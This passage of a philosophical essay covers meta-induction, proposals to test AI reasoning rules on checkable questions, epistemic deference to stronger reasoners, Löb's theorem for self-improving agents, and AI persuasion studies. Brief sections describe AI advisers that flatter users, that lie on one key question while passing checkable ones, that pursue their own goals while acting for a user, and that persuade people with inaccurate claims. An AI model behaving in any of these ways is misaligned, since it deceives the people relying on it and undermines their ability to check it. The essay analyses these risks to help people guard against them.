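The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this response into a mathematical argument, most fully in his book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). Before each observation, Schurz's reasoner, a meta-inductor, averages the predictions of several methods instead of studying ravens herself. She gives more weight to the methods with better records.

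In one version, a method's weight is e^(−ηL). Here L is the method's total loss so far, with a loss between 0 (a perfect prediction) and 1 (a complete miss) for each prediction, and η is a number that sets how fast weights fall. Suppose she consults three methods about a thousand ravens. The first always predicts black, the second always gives black a probability of 0.5, and the third always predicts another colour. With η at about 0.094, a complete miss cuts a method's weight by about 9 per cent. If every raven is black, her predictions change as follows:

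| Ravens seen | Weight of "black" | Weight of "0.5" | Weight of "another colour" | Her credence in black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.009 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.995 |

If we measure loss as the distance between her credence and the truth, she loses about 12 points over the thousand ravens. The best method loses none, so she does worse by an average of about 0.012 per prediction.

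A theorem from the study of machine learning limits how far behind she can fall in any possible world. Let N be the number of methods, T the number of predictions, L her own total loss, and L_best the total loss of the method that turns out best. The proof runs as follows:

1. At the start each method has a weight of 1, so the total weight is N.
2. At the end the total weight is at least e^(−ηL_best), because that is the weight of the best method alone.
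3. If she loses l on a prediction, the total weight after that prediction is at most e^(−ηl + η²/8) times what it was before. This follows from a standard inequality about averages. It means that she can lose a lot only if the total weight falls a lot.
4. After T predictions, the total weight is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8). Comparing this with step 2 gives L − L_best ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.
5. The right-hand side is smallest when η is √(8 ln N / T). Dividing by T then shows that her average loss exceeds the best method's by at most √((ln N)/(2T)).

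This limit is about 0.034 for 10 methods and 1,000 predictions. It rises only to 0.048 with 100 methods, and it falls to 0.0034 with 10 methods and 100,000 predictions.

The theorem holds however disorderly the world is, even if a demon chooses the colour of every raven. But there must be finitely many methods, and the meta-inductor must be able to see what each one predicts. She also has to know T in advance to set η, though slightly weaker limits hold if she doesn't. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, and the loss from the average of two predictions must never exceed the average of their losses.

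That last condition fails if she can only answer yes or no. Suppose one method always says "black", another always says "not black", and a demon who knows her rule makes her wrong every time. She loses all 1,000 points. But one of the two methods is right each time, so the better one loses at most 500. She avoids this problem by stating credences instead.

Schurz first uses the theorem to show that weighting methods by their success is a good policy in every world, compared with the methods available. He then argues from experience that methods that expect patterns to continue have so far done better than fortune-telling or counter-induction, so a meta-inductor should rely on them now. She doesn't have to assume that their success will last, because if runs started to break, she would shift her weight to Omar's method.

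This is real progress on the dispute between Ruth and Omar. Omar could weight methods by their past failures, but he would have no such guarantee. In the example, he would soon rely on the method that always predicts another colour and lose nearly a full point on each raven. If his strategy did well in some world, a meta-inductor could add it to her list of methods and do almost as well. The proof uses only deduction and arithmetic, so Omar can't dismiss it for relying on induction. It would not persuade the Tortoise, but Omar has never objected to deduction.

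Critics reply that being close to the best available method may be of little use. Someone who can consult only astrologers will do about as well as the best astrologer. Consulting every possible method doesn't help either. If she has one for each possible sequence of black and non-black ravens, N is 2 to the power of T, and the limit stays at about 0.59 however long she goes on. She could guarantee a lower average loss, 0.5, by always giving black a probability of 0.5. As the no-free-lunch theorem also shows, success depends on which possibilities a reasoner takes seriously to begin with.

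Tom Sterkenburg thinks Schurz comes remarkably close to justifying induction, but he argues that the second step supports relying on induction only for now. That step depends on a record that could change, so a meta-inductor has to keep checking the record. Ruth can accept this limit because she makes her predictions one at a time.

A guarantee that limits only average loss is less useful when a few questions matter much more than the rest. With 10 methods and 1,000 predictions, the theorem allows a meta-inductor to lose about 34 points more than the best method, and all of that extra loss could fall on the 34 most important questions.

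John Norton rejects the search for a universal rule. In his material theory of induction, facts about a subject determine which inferences are good. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of an element have the same melting point. She can't conclude the same about wax, because there are many kinds of wax. The theory describes scientific practice well, and it implies that any mind that knew the same chemistry would have the same reasons. But people learned that samples of an element have the same melting point through earlier inductions, and a mind that rejected those inductions would not accept this fact.

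### From checkable questions to hard ones

A meta-inductor has to find out how well each method did, so her policy gives no help with questions whose answers nobody can check. Carl Shulman, who wrote about digital minds with Nick Bostrom, has proposed a way to reach them. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, he suggested using AI systems to find out which rules of reasoning work. The proposal runs as follows:

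1. Write down possible rules for good reasoning in ordinary language.
2. Have AI systems follow different sets of rules when answering questions whose answers are knowable, and compare the results.
3. Choose a set that does well and is as small and simple as possible, so that nobody can rig it by writing in the desired answers.
4. Give an AI system an incentive to deceive people while it obeys the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
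5. Apply them to harder questions.

Shulman's best evidence that this could work comes from science. By his account, about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Under a system called Registered Reports, a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone has seen the results, which gives researchers less reason to search their data for something striking. Studies published this way have held up much better. People didn't need to agree on a theory of knowledge to discover this, because they could repeat the experiments and count how many held up.

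Some of the rules Shulman mentions would also apply to politics and philosophy. For instance, a reasoner could ask whether she would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political party. Shulman also points out that disputes about values often contain factual claims. People who wanted to bar women from certain professions said that women didn't want to enter them, but if that were true, the ban would have been unnecessary. Even a method that only exposed such false claims would settle part of many moral arguments.

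Shulman proposes to test the extension by giving systems only the information available in 1900 and asking them to forecast developments such as quantum mechanics. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which draws on his ideas, suggests that researchers could use forecasts about the next one to twelve months to find out which kinds of argument work, then apply the lessons to forecasts too distant to check in time. It recommends looking for lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. If the best method were a 100,000-word prompt that nobody could interpret, researchers wouldn't know whether to expect it to work elsewhere.

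These tests are hard to run. A newspaper article dated 2019 may contain corrections from 2021 that reveal the answer. Shulman also admits that history provides few independent examples. A program can learn from millions of games of Go, but there has been only one world economy. A system that has learned the right answers about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons exist, so that question is no longer an independent test.

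### Rival constitutions

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restates the plan as a contest between "epistemic constitutions". Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. The systems could differ in how much weight they gave intuitions, whether they preferred intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and how far they sacrificed a close fit with the data for a simpler theory. People would see which system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then either ask it about philosophy or combine the answers of several of the best.

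The post gives a chance of perhaps 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. It argues that humans know many things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after moving too far away to be seen. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, yet they acquired some. Developers who aimed directly at that ability might therefore do better.

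But humans with the same general intelligence disagree about most philosophical questions, so the analogy alone can't show that a mind that succeeds on checkable questions would reach the truth about the rest. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good moral reasoning might require starting with the right intuitions, and that reflection might only make a mind's mistaken beliefs more consistent.

### Two reasoners with the same record

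Suppose Iris and Jonas have answered 10,000 checkable questions. They gave the same answer to each one and got 9,600 right. Then someone asks whether stars beyond the range of any possible observation still exist. Iris says they do, because she expects the laws of physics to hold everywhere. Jonas says they don't, because he expects those laws to hold only where someone could observe the results.

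Neither a contest of the kind Shulman describes nor meta-induction can show whether Iris's rule is better than Jonas's, because the two rules give the same answer to every question that anyone could check. A meta-inductor gives them equal weight, so if Iris has a credence of 0.99 in the stars and Jonas has one of 0.01, it arrives at 0.5.

Shulman's demand for simple rules favours Iris, because Jonas needs an extra clause about what people can observe. A commenter on Forethought's website gives a related reason for believing in the stars. The best-supported theories of physics imply that the edge of the observable universe depends on where people happen to be, and that their location isn't special. This is a good reason to side with Iris, and scientists constantly rely on similar reasons.

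But the record alone doesn't supply that reason. Iris can say only that simple rules have done better on checkable questions. The rule "Prefer simple rules on checkable questions and complicated ones elsewhere" has exactly the same record as always preferring simple rules, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds. Iris therefore has to claim that simplicity counts in favour of a rule even where nobody can test it. That may well be true, but it is a substantive requirement, and Jonas could reject it without making a demonstrable mistake.

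Simplicity can't decide between two rules when neither is more complicated. Suppose Iris gives more weight to judgements about particular cases and Jonas to general principles. They might do equally well in mathematics and forecasting and still disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. Comparing their records would show that both are competent but do little to settle which of them is right about the surgeon.

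In a discussion on Forethought's website, another commenter objected that people can judge methods by asking whether the rules a system follows seem plausible in themselves, as well as by extrapolating from examples with known answers. One reply was to add questions whose answers people are sure of but nobody can verify. Both suggestions are sensible, but they rely on intuitions again, and a community of Omars would be sure of different answers.

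Even a perfect record on checkable questions is similarly limited as evidence about uncheckable ones. Suppose a reasoner is right about 95 per cent of checkable questions, and that either this skill carries over to uncheckable yes-or-no questions or its answers to them are no better than coin tosses. If a person's credence that the skill carries over is r, her credence that the reasoner is right about an uncheckable question should be 0.95r + 0.5(1 − r). This is 0.86 if r is 0.8, and 0.59 if r is 0.2. With r at 0.2, a perfect record would raise it only to 0.60. When the record is this good, her credence depends almost entirely on r, and testing the reasoner on more checkable questions can't settle what r should be.

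### Can experiments show that the skill carries over?

Researchers can train a system in mathematics and test whether it gets better at, say, biology. But they have to score its biology answers, so the experiment can show only that skill carries over from one checkable subject to another. If skill carried over widely, that would still be a reason to raise r, because it would suggest that subjects draw on a common ability. It would be weaker evidence about subjects in which nobody has ever been able to correct mistakes.

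Training Kimi K2.6 on games between copies of itself made it more favourable to causal decision theory. This experiment comes closer to testing cases where answers can't be checked, because nobody had scored the model's opinions about the theory. Training on a scored task can therefore change a model's philosophical views. But the change reflects how Kimi's trainers scored the games, so it isn't evidence that the model became better at philosophy.

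Models that understand decision theory better tend to favour evidential decision theory, and it is hard to know what this shows. It could be a sign that ability leads models towards the truth, but a believer in causal decision theory would say that they are converging on a mistake.

### A ladder of evaluators

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan that the post does not attribute to Shulman. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce better systems, which would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of Derek Parfit can see how good his work is without being able to match it.

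A commenter on Forethought's website saw no obvious reason to believe that checking reasoning is easier than producing it, and in some subjects it isn't. In chess, a beginner can recognise checkmate without being able to bring it about, but checking that a move is the best one available is about as hard as finding the best move. Some philosophical mistakes, such as a contradiction between two pages of a book, are easier to confirm than to find. Checking whether an argument has taken everything important into account is more like checking whether a chess move is the best one.

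Small errors could also build up. Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on a sound standard of good philosophy, and no later generation repairs a faulty one. The chance that the standard is still sound is about 60 per cent after 10 generations and 36 per cent after 20. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the post's author for Forethought, was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

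Developers could run several ladders and trust the answers they converge on. Convergence is good evidence when the ladders are independent, but language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Even without mistakes, the ladders might never converge. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a perfect follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than a perfect utilitarian.

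### Wei Dai's doubt

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and the methods of philosophy, doubts that whatever makes AI systems good at science will also make them good at philosophy. In an online exchange, Shulman said that AI could strengthen science's self-correcting processes, including cross-examination, consistency checks and forecasting, and apply them with few resources to every kind of question, including philosophical ones. Dai answered that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to make progress by different methods. He thought it would be suspicious if the same techniques happened to automate both. A Forethought interview with Dai discusses a danger this could create, that AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence might lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

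Another participant suggested that intelligence and careful thinking explain success in both cryptography and philosophy. Dai answered that cryptographers need both qualities, but most are not especially good philosophers. He suspected that philosophers also need good philosophical intuitions but couldn't explain what those are.

Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy supports a more optimistic answer. He holds that philosophy is one science among others, no more different from the others than they are from each other. Mathematicians don't run experiments either, and nobody concludes that mathematics has no reliable methods. But this doesn't settle what an AI system could learn from feedback, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line and philosophers have no agreed procedure of that kind.

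Dai challenges people who hold Williamson's view to produce a formal account of good philosophy comparable to Solomonoff's account of prediction. Solomonoff's prior depends on an arbitrary choice of computer, so science doesn't have a complete formal standard either. Still, new evidence can make up for a poor choice, at least on questions that evidence bears on. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* likewise says the main obstacle to automating good philosophy is the lack of a working definition of it, and offers a tentative one.

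Philosophy may also look harder than it is because of how people use the word. Physics and logic were once parts of philosophy, and each became a separate subject after people found reliable ways to study it. The questions still called philosophy are the ones nobody has found a reliable way to study. On this view, Dai is right that philosophy is exceptionally difficult, but that doesn't show its questions are of a special kind, and AI systems might find methods for more of them.

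Another test could use philosophical questions that science eventually answered. For example, Immanuel Kant thought people could know without observation that space obeys Euclid's geometry, but Einstein's theory of gravity later gave physicists good reason to reject that. Researchers could collect such questions, hide the answers, and see which ways of reasoning get them right. The results would be better evidence of how well those ways of reasoning work in philosophy than a mathematics score, though the questions science has answered may not resemble those it hasn't.

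Ethics would probably contribute nothing to the collection. Carlsmith points out that when people can't check a forecast about the distant future, they can still grade similar forecasts about the near future, but they have no similar check in ethics. They can record how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but that doesn't show whether it settled on the right answer. He does think that much of philosophy may just extend clear reasoning and habits that have worked in other subjects, such as preferring simple theories. If so, a contest on checkable questions could identify reasoners who are good at that part of philosophy, but not which of them had the right moral starting points.

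## When to defer to a more capable reasoner

If tests identify a better reasoner, a weaker one still has to decide how far to adopt its judgements, including on questions no test has covered. People make this decision all the time with doctors, weather forecasters and accountants, usually without following the reasoning behind the advice.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers have a simple formal account of deference. A woman treats a forecaster as an expert about rain if, on the supposition that the forecaster's credence in rain is x, her own credence is also x:

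Cr(rain | the forecaster's credence in rain is x) = x

When she hears that the forecaster is 80 per cent confident, she becomes 80 per cent confident too, whatever she thought before.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* why rules of this form fail for experts who are unsure of their own reliability. Suppose a woman knows that one of two geologists, Clara and Dev, is the expert on a rock formation, but not which. Clara is 70 per cent confident that she is the expert, and Dev is 40 per cent confident that Clara is. Under the rule, supposing that the expert's credence that Clara is the expert is 0.7, the woman's credence should also be 0.7. But only Clara has that credence, so under this supposition the woman should be certain that Clara is the expert. No coherent credences can satisfy the rule while leaving open that the expert has such doubts.

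Under a popular repair, people should adopt the credence the expert would have after learning who the expert is. This removes the contradiction, but it also permits deference to someone who is sure to be wrong. Suppose each geologist is 80 per cent confident that the other is the expert. The woman can still satisfy the repaired rule, because whichever geologist is the expert would correct the mistake on learning who the expert is. Yet if she let the expert place an even bet for her on which of them it was, she would always lose, whereas she would break even on average by tossing a coin.

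Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to use that person's credences over one's own in any decision, while keeping one's own goals. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. If Clara were 90 per cent confident that she was the expert, and Dev 80 per cent confident that he was, the woman could let whichever of them was the expert bet on who the expert is. She would always win, even though neither geologist is certain.

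They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. On the supposition that the expert's estimate of some quantity X is at least t, one's own estimate must be at least t:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure, if "reasonable" is defined broadly. Expecting the expert to do better on the Brier score alone is not enough.

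Most people defer to an expert on some questions and not others. In such cases they can trust an expert without copying her figures, even if she has no doubts about herself. The following figures adapt an example from Dorst and colleagues. Days come in four equally common kinds, and a woman can't tell which kind tomorrow will be:

| Kind of day | Does it rain? | Forecaster's credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
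| First | Yes | 1 |
| Second | Yes | 0.6 |
| Third | No | 0.6 |
| Fourth | No | 0 |

When the forecaster's credence is 0.6, it rains only half the time, so a woman who hears that figure should be 50 per cent confident of rain. Suppose a ticket costs 55 cents and pays $1 if it rains. Without a forecast, she won't buy it. The forecaster would buy it on the first three kinds of day, gaining 45 cents on two of them and losing 55 cents on the other, for an average gain of 8.75 cents across all four. Letting the forecaster decide is therefore better than deciding alone. But the woman would do better still if she could hear the forecast and correct for the overconfidence, because she would then buy only on the first kind of day and gain an average of 11.25 cents.

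### When a better adviser disagrees

Suppose a woman is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions of some kind, and her adviser is right about 95 per cent. In advance, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and her mistakes are independent of the adviser's. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Woman right | 0.665 | 0.035 |
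| Woman wrong | 0.285 | 0.015 |

If she and the adviser disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that the adviser is right is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 0.89. If they agree, the probability that both are right is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.015), or 0.98. She should accept the adviser's answer in both cases, but her own opinion still affects how confident she should be.

Several weaker reasoners can outweigh a stronger one. If four people who are each right 70 per cent of the time all disagree with the adviser, and everyone's mistakes are independent, the adviser is right with probability 0.39. But four people who learned the subject from the same textbook might count for little more than one.

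### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

If the adviser were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the woman's disagreement would hardly matter, because the adviser would be right with probability 0.998 even after she disagreed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom similarly argued that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more likely than people's to be true on most topics, so people should defer to it whenever feasible. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes this as a heuristic. Bostrom proposed it while discussing which values to give such a system. People may be wrong about what they want or what is right, and he thought a superintelligence could help them find out.

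The words "probably" and "on most topics" matter because a system that is better on average can be worse on a particular question, for instance if the person asking has information the system lacks. "Whenever feasible" may be a bigger restriction, because people can't adopt a belief they can't understand.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer illustrates this gap by imagining humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, the humans act for the ants, and a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do, including whether they would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers.

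Conitzer writes about how people could instruct a superintelligence, but the stories also show a limit on deference. Someone who can't follow an adviser's conclusions might still let it decide, as the woman did with the forecaster. That worked because she knew she wanted money. If she can't understand an adviser's options, she may have no preferences about them for the adviser to follow.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

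Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with their own reasons once an authority has given a judgement. Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the authority's judgement should replace those reasons, an idea she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Jennifer Lackey has argued that the person should add the authority's judgement to their own reasons, perhaps giving it great weight.

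The main argument for replacement is about track records. The woman will be right 95 per cent of the time if she always follows the adviser, but only 92.5 per cent of the time if she follows her own opinion in a tenth of their disagreements, chosen without special insight.

But someone who adds the adviser's judgement to her own reasons need not do this. If she weighs them correctly, she will always accept the adviser's answer, with a credence of 0.98 when her own reasons agree with it and 0.89 when they don't. Someone who replaces her reasons with the adviser's judgement will have a credence of 0.95 in both cases. The average squared penalty for inaccuracy is about 0.046 for adding and about 0.048 for replacing. Adding is slightly more accurate because it uses more information.

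A defender of replacement can answer that real people overrate their own reasons, so those who try to weigh them will overrule the adviser too often. If so, replacement is a good method for people with this weakness, but it doesn't follow that their own reasons are no longer evidence.

Lackey objects that letting an authority's judgement replace one's own reasons can trap people in corrupt communities. Suppose a man has good grounds, as far as he can tell, for treating the leader of his sect as an authority. If the leader announces that outsiders deserve to die, the man's horror at this is a reason to doubt the leader. But if he has replaced his own reasons with the leader's judgement, he can't use that horror as a reason for doubt.

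Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI makes such problems worse. A doctor who lets a system's diagnosis replace her own reasoning may not learn which features of the scan mattered, so she loses her own grounds for the diagnosis without gaining new ones. Lange adds that AI systems don't hesitate or show their reasoning, which makes their failures hard to notice. This is less true of language models that express uncertainty and write out their reasoning, although the written reasoning may not show how they reached the answer.

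Lange recommends that a user withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. Lange presents this as a version of the view that people should add an authority's judgement to their own reasons. In routine cases, though, the user ends up believing what she would have believed if the authority's judgement had replaced her reasons. Her own reasons matter mainly because she can use them to recognise when a case isn't routine.

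This debate assumes that an AI system can be an authority. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that philosophers usually define an authority as someone who gives testimony, and that testimony normally requires an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack. Some philosophers have changed the definitions to include AI. Bell prefers to reason about a system as if it were a human witness, while keeping track of the differences.

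One difference Bell mentions is that language models tend to flatter their users. Suppose the adviser in the earlier example repeats the woman's opinion half the time and gives its honest answer the other half. If it agrees with her, the probability that they are right falls to 0.81. If it disagrees, it must be giving its honest answer, so it is right with probability 0.89, as before. She should therefore be more confident in its answer when it contradicts her.

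### When the dispute is about the standard

The woman could apply these figures because she already knew how reliable the adviser was. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says that a novice can choose between experts who disagree by assessing either the issue itself or the experts' reliability. Philosophers since Alvin Goldman have mostly recommended the second. But in some disputes, a person's view of who is reliable depends on her view of the issue.

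In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argued that people should usually judge an adviser's reliability without relying on their own answer to the disputed question. But in one of his examples, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about nearly every related question, such as whether human beings have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about those related questions, so she has grounds to think that Beth is probably wrong about abortion too. If Ann set aside her views on the related questions as well, Elga argued, she might be left with so little to go on that there would be no fact about how reliable she would consider Beth. He concluded that Ann need not treat Beth as equally likely to be right.

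Elga's reasoning lets people keep their convictions when someone disagrees, but it also lets Omar keep his. He expects that letting Ruth bet on the next raven would lose money. Ruth can't win his trust by citing her past successes, because under his rule they count against her.

David Christensen puts more weight on having independent grounds for judging another reasoner's reliability. In his best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The first can't dismiss her friend's answer just because she got $43 herself. She has to judge her friend's reliability without relying on the disputed calculation, and then she should see that either of them might be wrong.

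When a dispute spreads to related questions, people may run out of independent grounds for judging each other's reliability. Christensen argued in 2011 that this reduces the pressure to change one's mind. A person should move a long way towards someone else's opinion if she has strong independent reasons to think that person reliable, but not merely because she lacks independent reasons to think otherwise. The arithmetic supports this. If the woman who is right 70 per cent of the time learned that the adviser's answers on this topic were no better than coin tosses, she should stay 70 per cent confident in her own answer. If the adviser were right 95 per cent of the time, she should be only 11 per cent confident in it. If she has no idea which is closer to the truth, she can't find out from the disagreement itself.

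Someone who accepts induction can use an advanced AI system's record on questions she can check as independent grounds for deferring to it about what counts as good reasoning. That record supports its views on questions she can't check only as far as its skill carries over to them. She can also look for common ground within the dispute. If the system shows her that two of her principles conflict, she can confirm this without trusting it. But if it recommends giving less weight to judgements about particular cases and more to general principles, she may have little besides her present standard to assess that advice.

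### Löb's theorem and stronger successors

A mind could avoid relying on records if it could prove that its own reasoning, or its adviser's, is sound, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits such proofs. The theorem applies to a formal reasoner that accepts only what it can prove from fixed axioms that include basic arithmetic. The reasoner's system is sound if everything it proves is true. To prove its system sound, the reasoner would have to prove, for every claim P, that if the system proves P, then P is true. Löb showed in 1955 that the system can prove this only for claims it can prove anyway.

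Write □P for "the system proves P", and suppose the system proves □P → P, where the arrow means "if … then". Löb's argument then runs as follows:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within the system, to □L → P. Roughly, L says, "If the system proves this sentence, then P."
2. The system can reason about its own proofs. It can therefore prove that if it proves L, it also proves □L → P.
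3. It can also prove that if it proves L, it proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
4. Combining these, it proves □L → □P.
5. By assumption it proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
6. But that is equivalent to L, so the system proves L, and therefore also □L.
7. From □L and □L → P, it proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". If the system proved that any proof it had of "0 = 1" would be correct, it would also prove "0 = 1". A consistent system can't prove "0 = 1", so it can't prove that all its own proofs are correct.

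Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improving AI in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering building a faster successor with the same rule and axioms. It can't work out each of the successor's choices in advance, so it would like to reason that the successor will act only on proofs and that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the second claim. The agent might be able to prove that a successor with weaker axioms was sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Giving the successor stronger axioms doesn't help, because a general proof that the stronger system was sound would also prove the agent's own system sound.

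Löb's theorem limits what a reasoner can prove, but people defer to others without proof. An agent could also prove something narrower, such as that its successor will never send a particular command, or it could rely on probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later credences. Roughly, if it supposes that its credence in a claim will later be above some level, its current credence, given that supposition, is at least about that level, which resembles total trust. This result concerns a reasoner's long-run trust in itself, so it doesn't show that a weaker mind should trust any particular stronger one.

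A proof of soundness would also not be enough reason for the weaker mind to trust the system that produced it, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own soundness.

### Competence and honesty

So far, except when it flattered the woman, the adviser has told her what it believed. Suppose instead that it has a 10 per cent chance of giving the answer it believes to be false. Its stated answers are then right 86 per cent of the time overall, and 72 per cent of the time when it disagrees with her. If the chance of a lie is above about 28 per cent, she should keep her own answer, even though the adviser knows far more than she does.

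The adviser's record might not reveal the danger, because an adviser that wanted to mislead people about one important question could answer all the checkable ones truthfully. The woman therefore needs evidence about the adviser's aims as well as its knowledge. Even an honest adviser could tell her falsehoods that it believed, if its designer had given it a prior that served the designer's interests. Hanson thinks a reasoner should correct for that sort of origin.

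The distinction also limits what total trust can justify. In Dorst and colleagues' account, a person uses the expert's credences to pursue her own goals. An AI system that acts for her may instead pursue its own goals, and it may not reveal its credences.

### Is being convinced a sign of truth?

A person might hope to avoid deferring at all by having the stronger reasoner explain its case until she sees for herself that it is right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give reasons for caution. In their first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a chat about something unrelated to politics:

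| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, they trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

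Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

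These results about accuracy are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign some persuaders to make false claims. The experiments also didn't test whether true conclusions are easier to argue for, because every persuader argued for the proposal the researchers had set. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so talking to one of them could leave a person better informed.

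Still, the results bear on what a person should infer from having changed her mind. Being convinced is evidence for a claim only if an adviser is more likely to convince her when the claim is true. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that an adviser could convince a woman of a true claim 48 per cent of the time and of a false one 40 per cent. If she was 50 per cent confident in a claim beforehand, being convinced should raise her confidence only to about 55 per cent. If the adviser could convince her of a false claim just 1 per cent of the time, her confidence should rise to about 98 per cent.

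The last figure might suit a short mathematical proof that she could check line by line. The first seems to fit a rapid conversation with dozens of factual claims that she has no time to look up. She can improve her position by slowing the conversation down, checking a random sample of the claims, or asking a second adviser to look for mistakes, provided the advisers don't share errors or goals.

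Waiting before acting on a new conviction also helps, because much of the conviction may fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But true convictions can fade as well as false ones, so a person who loses one still needs other evidence to know whether she was right to lose it.
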